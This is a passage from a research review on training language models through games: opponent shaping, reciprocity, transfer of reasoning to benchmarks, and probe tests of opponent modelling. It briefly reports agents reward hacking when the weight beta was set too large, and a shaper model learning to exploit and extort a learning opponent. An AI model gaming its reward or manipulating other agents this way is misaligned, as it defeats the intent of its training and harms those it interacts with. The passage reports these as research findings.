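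In this example, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a generous action has an ordinary advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +1 for player 2. If player 1's discounted past advantages sum to +2, the action's modified advantage for player 1 is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 \times 2 = 1.3$. If they sum to −2, it is $-0.5 - 1.8 = -2.3$. The table also includes a greedy action with the opposite effects.

| Player 1's action | Past sum +2 | Past sum −2 |
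|---|---|---|
| Generous (−0.5 for player 1, +1 for player 2) | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Greedy (+0.5 for player 1, −1 for player 2) | −1.3 | +2.3 |

Training produces reciprocity by making generosity more likely after good treatment and greed more likely after bad treatment. The sum is empty in the first round, so the extra term does not directly make a generous opening more likely. In a sample game from the original work, two trained agents started greedily and gradually became cooperative.

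Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update can be rewritten using products of the two players' advantages. They also prove that their extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which they present as a guarantee of stability. The drawback is that agents that reach constant mutual defection, an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, get no push to leave.

The formula uses both players' advantages, so the trainer must know both players' rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players, which adds one such term for each other player.

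### Advantage Alignment with language models

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B and computed advantages with their group baseline, which compares games that share the same random starting conditions. The baseline is especially important for the past sum. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that draws several winning hands will earn a lot from any partner, so without the baseline, a high past sum might reflect luck rather than good treatment by the partner. Comparing games with the same hands removes most of that luck.

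Past agents from the buffer served as opponents in about half of the training games. The next table shows the average points per round when the trained agents played each other and two other types of player, cooperators and greedy players. Where the two players' scores differ, the first number is the score of the first player named. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players follow fixed rules, and the score for two cooperators is calculated from those rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the models trained on summed rewards, and the greedy players are the models trained on individual rewards.

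| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | 127.5 | 49.9 |
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Trained and trained | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Trained and greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Trained and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

The trained agents did much better together than greedy agents, and greedy opponents gained little from them. In a sample game of Trust-and-Split, a trained agent answered a greedy claim with one of its own and cooperated again once its partner did. New agents trained against frozen copies of these agents learned to cooperate with them, while agents trained the same way against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

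These averages combine successful and failed runs. In both splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46 of a possible 50, which is higher than the average in the table.

The failed runs also affect the finding that trained agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, if the two greedy runs treated cooperators roughly as other greedy agents did, the other six runs earned about 43 points and left the cooperators about 44, so those six hardly exploited them. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 points to 114, so even the successful runs exploited cooperators in that game. These figures are only estimates, because Piche and colleagues don't report these results by run. Some exploitation is unsurprising, since a self-interested agent has little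 reason to hold back against a partner who never retaliates.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributed. These results come from three runs per version.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term ($\beta = 0$) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

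Only the extra term was necessary in every game. The buffer made a large difference in Split No-Comm but none in Trust-and-Split, where the group baseline was essential. The group baseline could not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no random starting conditions. Three runs are few when about one in four fails anyway, but all three would fail by chance less than 2% of the time.

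Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs to a mismatch that developed between the probabilities the model assigned to its replies when it generated them and those used in training. The updates became unreliable, and the model's language drifted. When Olmo 3, another open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on Trust-and-Split, all three runs failed, producing malformed text after about 400 steps. These runs used the settings chosen for Qwen, so tuning might have helped, but so far the evidence for the method in language models comes from one model family.

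The weight $\beta$ also needed tuning, and it ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split. The agents became greedy if it was too small. If it was too large, they could engage in reward hacking by making their own advantages negative. The product of two negative advantages is positive, so the extra term increased even though both players did worse than expected.

The results are good evidence that training can teach a language model to reciprocate, but weaker evidence that the model learned to predict its partner. The formula rewards reciprocity directly, and the prompt lists what the partner did in earlier rounds. A model can therefore play tit-for-tat by copying the partner's last move, without predicting the next one.

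### ShapeLLM

Advantage Alignment calculates a player's influence from a formula. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, instead let a model discover its influence by trial and error. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one model, the shaper, against an ordinary learner. Both start from Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and each move is a single token. Training proceeds in trials:

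1. The two models play 20 rounds of a game, in five copies at once.
2. The ordinary learner updates its parameters with PPO to earn more in such a 20-round episode.
3. They repeat this until they have played five episodes.
4. The shaper updates its own parameters to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

The shaper can earn reward for a move that loses it points now but changes what the opponent learns. The idea comes from Lu and colleagues, who treated each episode as one move in a longer game about the players' policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified their design with a recurrent network, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt, which lists the last moves and how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far. The shaper does not see the opponent's parameters.

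The models played five games. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, going straight earns 3 against a player who swerves, but two players who go straight lose 5 each. In Stag Hunt, hunting stag together earns 4 each, while hunting hare is safer but earns less. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, and a second version raises the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

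| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost all the time against an opponent that almost always cooperated. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. The opponent earned 0.10 a round when it could have earned at least 1 by defecting. It probably kept cooperating because it rarely defected, so its updates contained little evidence that defection earns more. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test whether the opponent would recover with more training.

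The shaper got nearly the same results against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50, still above the score for mutual cooperation. When an ordinary learner received counts of past outcomes within each episode, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection, so this information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

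It is less clear how much of the success came from steering the opponent's learning. In matching pennies, the opponent could have kept its average loss at zero by choosing at random. Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the opponent's learning rate in this game to a tenth of the usual value, less than half the shaper's, because faster learners settled on predictable play. The shaper may simply have learned a best response to a slowly changing opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the shaper had the lower learning rate, and the opponent's early cooperation kept it in an unprofitable habit.

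In Stag Hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, and the shaper solved a coordination problem that 90% of ordinary pairs failed to solve. In the prisoner's dilemma with the bonus, the shaper taught an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate. The shaper itself had no temptation to exploit a cooperator, because it gets 6 from mutual cooperation and 4 from exploitation. But the experimenters chose this cooperative aim by changing the reward. With the ordinary reward, the same method produced almost complete exploitation.

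### Exploiting a learner and cooperating with one

Opponent shaping can serve two aims. ShapeLLM trains one player to maximise what it gets from an opponent that doesn't shape in return. Whether the opponent also benefits depends on the game. Piche and colleagues wanted agents that do well together and are hard to exploit, and they trained both players with the same method.

Lu and colleagues' method learned to exploit ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but two agents trained with it learned to cooperate, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes. LOLA's result was between exploitation and cooperation. Against an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28, better than its opponent's −1.54, but both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, who averaged −1.99.

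In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain how exploitation can turn into cooperation. An agent does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, which means cooperating just often enough that the learner does best by cooperating more, while keeping the larger share of the reward. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both end up cooperating. Training therefore requires a mixture of partners, because agents learn to extort by playing ordinary learners and then learn to cooperate by playing others that also try to shape their partners' learning.

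Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce cooperation if the opponents are varied enough. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the game, on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learner and half against fixed players with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to infer from the moves which opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting on each other when they trained only against another learner, or when they were given the opponent's identity.

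Weis and colleagues also tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against the random players learned to adapt to each of them within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this adaptation to extort it. Two such extortioners became cooperative when trained against each other.

This result limits what we can conclude from the greedy outcomes with language models. Piche and colleagues' agents still became greedy when they trained against the buffer without the extra term. But a buffer contains only earlier versions of the same model, which may all have been becoming greedier, while random players include some that reward cooperation and some that punish defection. Weis and colleagues tested only small networks, but they expect varied opponents to help language models too, because language models also adapt to what they read in a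 conversation.

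## Tests of transfer from games to other reasoning

Some researchers train models on games mainly to improve their reasoning on other tasks. Reinforcement learning on maths needs problems with known answers, which people have to write or collect. A game program can generate new positions without limit and check every result, and in self-play the opponent gets stronger as the model improves. A player who lists the possible replies to a bet and works out the expected value of each practises habits useful in a probability problem or a proof by cases. If such habits carry over, a few simple games could replace part of the human-written training material.

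Most tests of transfer from games to other reasoning use maths and science questions, which involve no opponent. A higher score can show that a model reasons better, but not that it has learned to reason about other agents.

### SPIRAL's results on eight benchmarks

After training models on SPIRAL's three games, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested them on eight benchmarks. Six contain maths problems, many from competitions such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives average scores over all eight. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's winning games, as before.

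| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, three self-play runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same average, and doubling the number of games used for imitation training brought no improvement.

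The gains were much smaller for the last two models. The Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model had already been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues also report a rise from 74.1 to 75.9 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the eight scores they publish average 74.3 before training and 75.3 after, a gain of 1.0 rather than 1.8.

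### What a count of reasoning patterns can show

To find out what had carried over, Liu, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the model's reasoning from 290 games of Kuhn poker, mostly wins, and from 46,792 attempts at maths problems. GPT-4.1 looked for recurring patterns in a sample and then counted them. The table gives the share of texts that contained each pattern late in training.

| Pattern | Poker | Maths |
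|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

The similar percentages in the first row don't establish transfer, although Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as near-perfect transfer. Many maths solutions work through cases even without any training on games. Better evidence would be a rise in the maths column that doesn't occur in a model trained the same way without games, but they did not make that comparison.

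The categories are also loose. Two examples are labelled pattern recognition. In the poker one, a player holding a jack decides that a bet might exploit an opponent who calls aggressively, and in the maths one, the model notices that the sum of three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. These have little in common except the label. The poker player is also wrong, because a bluff loses money against someone who calls too often. In an example of case analysis, the trained model answers a three-part question under the headings "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3", which only repeats the question's own division. Counts like these can show that a model's writing has changed, but not that the change raised its scores.

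### Models that debate or cooperate

Of these tests, only the one by Yuan and colleagues involves interaction with another agent. They placed the MARSHAL models in two existing systems that answer questions through conversation between agents. In Multi-Agent Debate, models argue for and against an answer. In AutoGen, an assistant and a second agent work on the answer together. The scores are averages over seven maths, science and general benchmarks.

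| Model | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi specialist | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Generalist | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The generalist gained 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. Its largest gains on single benchmarks come from few questions. The 10-point gain on AIME in AutoGen is three more correct answers out of 30, and the 7.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond in debate is 15 more out of 198. But an 8-billion-parameter version also improved in both systems, by 2.6 and 3.9 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

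Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for AutoGen. The specialists' results support only the claim about debate. The two competitive specialists did better than the Hanabi specialist in debate, but the poker specialist did just as well as the Hanabi specialist in AutoGen. In a separate test, leaving Hanabi out of the generalist's training lowered its score by 1.8 points in AutoGen and 0.7 in debate, which gives the conclusion more support.

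In debates on GPQA-Diamond, coordination failures, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5 percentage points after training, while formatting errors and similar problems fell by about 7. In one AutoGen conversation, the trained model noticed that its partner had given an answer without the usual closing word and guessed that the partner was unsure. This looks like reasoning about another agent, but the better coordination might come from reinforcement learning in general, since no comparison model had received similar training without games.

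When the models answered alone, the generalist's average was about level with SPIRAL's, and the generalist's gain of 2.1 points is doubtful. About 85% of that gain comes from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. In debate, the untrained model scored 80.7 on AQUA, about twice its score alone. Debate is unlikely to double a model's ability at algebra. Yuan and colleagues used different grading programs for the two settings, and the single-agent one may have marked many correct answers wrong because of their format.

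### Writing new games automatically

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each used three hand-written games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent more. GPT-5 wrote each game's rules and then its code, working within templates based on SPIRAL's three games. Fixed code in the templates assigns rewards and controls what each player sees. In one new card game, the players add up their cards and compare the remainders after dividing the totals by a set number. In one new board game, a player loses by completing a square.

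Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so a program replayed random games to check that each game ended, that the two rewards summed to zero and that hidden cards stayed hidden. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote its own version from the rules alone, and both versions had to give the same result in 60 replayed games. Li and colleagues tested these checks by planting 30 faults in the three original games. The checks caught all 30, but only the comparison between versions caught a program that declared the loser the winner.

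GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. Those 26 and the three originals have 336 variants in total. Of these, 163 change the rules or the size of the game, and 173 change only how the text presents it.

The student model trained in two stages. In the first, distillation, it learned to imitate the reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself. In the second, it trained by self-play. SPIRAL's separate baselines become unreliable when the model plays each of several hundred variants only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore introduced CRAB, a baseline that also uses results from other games:

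$$b_i = \frac{K\,\bar{y}_i + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}, \qquad A_k = R_i - b_i - \lambda V(s_k).$$

Here $R_i$ is the result of game $i$, and $\bar{y}_i$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The number $m$ is a prediction from a linear model fitted to earlier results across the whole collection, using features such as the rules, board size and seat. The setting $\kappa$ determines the prediction's weight. $V(s_k)$ is the template's estimate of how good the position at decision $k$ is for the player to move, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that estimate, 0.5 in the experiments.

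With $K = 4$ and $\kappa = 4$, the two sources have equal weight. If the other four plays average 0.5 and the linear model predicts 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. A move in a won game then has an advantage of 0.7 if made from an even position ($V = 0$) and 0.4 if made from a favourable one ($V = 0.6$).

Li and colleagues froze a partly trained model and measured how far each baseline was from the true expected result. The mean squared error was 0.240 for the batch average alone, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.096 for the combination.

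Training on a larger collection of games also reduced draws, which give the model little to learn from. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from about 10% of matches to between 25% and 31% as the models improved. On the larger collection, they stayed near or below 15%.

### How much comes from games and how much from self-play

Li and colleagues tested the models on 13 benchmarks covering maths, knowledge, logic puzzles and tasks such as tracking objects that change places. They also distilled the same teacher's reasoning on ordinary logic, spatial and maths problems, using the same number of tokens.

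| Model | Before | Distilled, no games | Distilled, SPIRAL's games | Distilled, all games | Self-play added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points in total. It would have gained 15.3 points from imitating a larger teacher model on ordinary problems. Imitating the teacher on games instead added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4. Games therefore account for at most 4.1 points, about a fifth of the total, and most of the rest came from copying the teacher's reasoning. By the same calculation, games account for at most 5.9 of the 19.6 points gained by Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.6 of the 11.1 gained by GLM-4-9B. For Mistral-Nemo, imitation on games scored 5.8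 points lower than imitation on ordinary problems, and self-play recovered only 0.9 points.

Two further results fit the view that the student mostly learned how to reason at length. When Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, well below the untrained model's score, because the student had learned to answer without reasoning first. With the reasoning included, about 1,000 recorded games were enough to reach 62.3, and adding more made little difference. Adding variety helped more. Going from 4 families of games to 23, with the same number of recorded games, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

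Even the 1.7-point advantage may partly reflect a poor choice of maths problems for the comparison data. Nearly all of the advantage came from the maths tests, where training on the games gave a score of 45.7 and training on the ordinary problems gave 40.6. This is surprising, because 43% of the ordinary data was competition maths. Li and colleagues point out that the new games require arithmetic. That could explain an advantage over tic-tac-toe, but it hardly explains an advantage over maths problems.

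The gains from self-play are also slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues used the final version of each distilled model but the best of several checkpoints from self-play. This selection alone could explain the 0.3-point gain for GLM-4-9B. Qwen3-4B-Base, however, scored above its starting point at every checkpoint they tested. With SPIRAL's baseline in place of CRAB, self-play on the same games raised that model's score only to 62.7.

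The model that improved more at playing games improved less on the benchmarks. The model trained only on SPIRAL's games gained 1.9 points on the benchmarks, and self-play raised its share of short series won against Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 26.7% to 33.5%. The model trained on all the games gained 2.4 points, and its share of series won rose from 39.7% to 42.5%. The series used game variants that neither model had trained on.

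### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A player may fold in poker because a bet usually means a strong card, or because it has calculated the expected value of calling. Both folds earn the same reward. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that rewards based only on the result therefore teach rules of thumb specific to one game as readily as reasoning useful elsewhere.

They kept SPIRAL's games and training method but had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games. The transferability score $\varphi$, from 0 to 1, is high when the reasoning uses abstract concepts, a clear structure and general principles. The evolution score $\psi$, from −1 to 1, is high when the reasoning deepens during the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. If $A$ is SPIRAL's advantage, the new advantage is

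$$A' = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi.$$

A win with $A = 0.7$ gets 0.9 if both scores are at their highest. If both are at their lowest, it gets −0.2, and training makes the winning replies less likely.

Multiplying by $\varphi$ oddly penalises defeats more when the reasoning is abstract. A loss with $A = -1.3$ keeps its full penalty when the reasoning is abstract ($\varphi = 1$) but has none when the reasoning is specific to the game ($\varphi = 0$). So $\varphi$ makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost them, but doesn't reward abstraction itself. Only $\psi$ favours a way of reasoning regardless of the result.

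The following averages over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks come from the individual scores that Feng, Yin and colleagues publish for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| SPIRAL, re-run by Feng, Yin and colleagues | 37.5 |
| With $\varphi$ only | 40.8 |
| With $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | 43.3 |

The full method beat the re-run of SPIRAL by 5.8 points but fell short of the 44.5 that Liu, Yu and colleagues report for SPIRAL itself. The re-run gained less than half as much as the original, so the improvement may come partly from a weak baseline. Human raters found the new model's reasoning more abstract, scoring it 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL, so the method did change the model's writing as intended.

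Training for transfer may also work against opponent modelling. GPT-4's instructions give "Opponents usually..." as an example of reasoning that should get the lowest mark for general principles. But a poker player who has noticed what opponents usually do may be reasoning well about them, even if the observation doesn't help with algebra. The evolution score does reward adapting to the opponent, but adaptation makes up only a quarter of that score.

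### Whether other training would have done as much

The main objection to these results is that base models improve after almost any reinforcement learning. A base model may already be able to solve many problems but fail to reason at length or to put its answer where the grading program checks. Training on any content raises scores if it corrects these habits. Liu, Yu and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, citing *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which rewards unrelated to good reasoning strengthen behaviour the model already had.

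The same model can score differently depending on how it is tested. On the benchmark MATH500, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured 73.4 for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base; Feng, Yin and colleagues measured 65.8; and Li and colleagues measured 63.2. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 10 points, roughly twice what SPIRAL's self-play added on that benchmark.

SPIRAL's experiments with fixed opponents are the best evidence against the objection. After training on Kuhn poker, the self-play model averaged 43.4 on the eight benchmarks, compared with 34.0 for the untrained model. Models trained against Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite scored lower than the untrained model, averaging 29.6 and 33.4. Reinforcement learning on a game was therefore not enough by itself to raise the average.

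But the results behind these averages differ by subject. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained model scored 47.2, the model trained against Gemini 55.5 and the self-play model 57.7. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores were 30.6, 35.3 and 37.0. Training against Gemini thus produced about three quarters of self-play's gain on these two benchmarks, which is consistent with the objection. On competition maths problems from the AMC, however, training against Gemini lowered the score from 42.4 to 29.8, while self-play raised it to 61.2.

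Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly on 12,000 maths problems, which raised its average to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play did. Adding self-play after the maths training raised the average by another 2.1 points, to 48.1, whereas self-play alone had raised the base model's average by 10.5. Most of the gain from self-play therefore overlaps with the gain from ordinary training. The 2.1-point gain is similar to those for the Llama and DeepSeek models and to the 2.4 points in GameSmith.

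Self-play on games therefore seems to add a little to models that can already reason, usually less than 3 points. In GameSmith's comparison of baselines, however, self-play with SPIRAL's baseline slightly lowered the scores of Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B. None of the four projects gave an already trained model the same amount of further reinforcement learning on maths, so the gain might come from extra training of any kind.

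## Diagnostic tests of opponent modelling

A model can win a game without representing its opponent. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, each choosing 0 or 1. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. If the hider always repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss, the seeker can win nearly every round by looking at the previous one, without any idea of what the hider wants or expects. A bad forecast may also lead to the best choice. If the hider will choose 1 with probability 0.95, a seeker who estimates 0.55 makes the same choice as one who estimates 0.95.

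### Predicting an action and tracking a belief

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, turned this game into a test. In each condition, a language model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against a program, gaining 1 point for each round it wins and losing 1 for each round it loses. Some of the programs follow simple rules like the one above. Three others update explicit beliefs about the model, and are named ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2 after theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. ToM0 estimates how often the model chooses each number, while ToM1 and ToM2 treat the model as a learner that adapts to them.

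The experimenters can read these programs' internal states, so in every round they know $q_t$, the probability that the opponent will choose 1, and $b_t$, the probability that the opponent assigns to the model choosing 1. Suppose the model is the seeker and $b_t$ is 0.6. The hider expects a 1 and tries to avoid a match, so it leans towards 0, and $q_t$ is below 0.5. A model could learn from past rounds that the hider is likely to choose 0 without working out what the hider expects. Xie and colleagues score estimates of both quantities by mean squared error and compare the results with the error from always answering 0.5.

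They first trained Qwen2.5-7B by supervised learning to choose the winning action. Against ToM2, its average score per match as seeker was −13.5 before this training and 2.3 afterwards. When it played the hider, the average improved by about 13 points, to −1.2. Choosing at random averages 0 against any opponent in this game, so the model may only have become harder to predict. A second version, trained to write a prediction before its action, also played better against ToM2. But its error in estimating $q_t$ was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5, and its estimates of $b_t$ were also worse than the constant answer.

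Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Starting from the second version, Xie and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct predictions of the opponent's action and correct responses to those predictions. The final model scored 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider against the program that repeats wins and switches after losses, but only 1.0 and 0.5 against ToM2. In another run, they rewarded accurate estimates of $q_t$ directly. The model's estimate, stated prediction and action then agreed with each other at least 99% of the time, but its estimates had an error of 0.117, worse than the 0.078 from always guessing 0.5. That run trained on only 300 decisions, so it is weak evidence against prediction rewards in general.

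### Telling the model who it faces

Supervised training on the probabilities themselves worked much better, as long as the prompt gave the opponent's type, settings and starting state. The prompt did not include the opponent's current beliefs or the rules for updating them. The table gives errors in estimating $q_t$. For comparison, always answering 0.5 gave an error of 0.059 on the matches in the first two rows.

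| Qwen2.5-7B | Opponent described in the test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Yes | 0.081 |
| Trained with descriptions | Yes | 0.010 |
| Same model, new matches | Yes | 0.012 |
| Same model, new matches | No | 0.052 |
| Trained further, always with descriptions | No | 0.049 |
| Trained further, half the time without | No | 0.034 |

Without the description, the error more than quadrupled. The settings were the same in every match, so the description mainly told the model which of three familiar opponents it faced. The model had apparently learned how each one behaves but not how to recognise them from their play. Part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar prompt, since the model had never trained without a description. Practice without descriptions reduced the error by about a third overall, improving predictions of ToM1 and ToM2 but worsening those of ToM0.

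OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without special training for the game, had the same difficulty. When the prompt supplied the exact update rules, its estimates of $q_t$ were within 0.001 of the truth in 96% of cases, so it could do the calculation. When it was given only the history of play, its error in $q_t$ was about 0.06, and asking it to estimate $b_t$ first made no reliable difference. Its estimates of $b_t$ were less accurate than always guessing 0.5. A predictor trained on other matches estimated $q_t$ from the same histories with an error of 0.019, so the histories contained useful information.

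In a further test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one. It received either its own estimate of $b_t$ or the true value. The true value cut its error in $q_t$ from 0.043 to 0.015 and raised the share of best choices from 67% to 96%. The effect is large, but the task becomes easy once the belief is known, because a hider who expects a 1 will usually choose 0.

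### Beliefs in the activations

A model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information in models' activations, the numbers their layers compute as they process text. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, without training them on games. The models played repeated games with two actions, three-player Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and has to hide this from the others.

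The method is a linear probe. If $h$ stands for the activations just before the model acts, the probe predicts a hidden fact $z$, such as another player's card, by

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + c).$$

The experimenters fit each probe's $W$ and $c$ on games where they know the answer and leave the language model unchanged. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to a direct question. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from many correct answers while the models got none. But a similar predictor trained on the raw facts in the prompt stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium. The models had therefore computed something from these facts that a linear formula could not.

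The first failure occurs when models form beliefs about an opponent from its observed play. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each chose A, probes of the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each opponent had different habits in red and blue rounds.

Beliefs also became less responsive over time. By Bayes' rule, seeing action $a$ should change the log-odds between opponent types $z$ and $z'$ by

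$$\log \frac{\pi_z(a)}{\pi_{z'}(a)},$$

where $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that type $z$ chooses $a$. If one type chooses A 63% of the time and the other 28%, a single A should move an undecided observer to 69% confidence in the first type. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. In the repeated games, the correlation between the updates read from the models' activations and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

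The second failure is in turning beliefs into actions. In the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best response to the belief decoded from its activations. Llama's own play achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, while the best response to its decoded belief would have achieved about 97%. The best response to the decoded belief beat the models' own play in about 95% of games, but this figure is less informative because it counts any gain, however small, and a model loses a little whenever it gives the worse action even a small probability.

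### Decodable beliefs and beliefs that guide action

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the opponent, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, so that they indicated a different opponent, and checked whether the model then acted as it would against that opponent. In the repeated games, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. With gpt-oss in Kuhn poker, the result was close to chance.

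The decoded beliefs therefore influence the model's actions, but only weakly. The model might instead act on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues argue that even then, the model would be failing to use accurate information that was easily available. Their payoff comparison supports this argument, because it doesn't depend on which representation determines the choice.

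A model can also play well without a decodable belief about its opponent. In the hardest version of the task, where the model had to identify the opponent from two possible payoff tables, the opponent's type was least decodable. Yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It could have responded to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

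One cause of the bad choices was Llama's preference for the action labelled A, which had nothing to do with opponents and followed the letter when the experimenters reversed the order of the options. The prompts also demanded an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, mostly avoided the letter bias and stated more accurate beliefs when asked. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first, and a best response to its own stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. The gap between belief and action is therefore smaller in newer models, at least in the simplest games.

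### Distance from equilibrium

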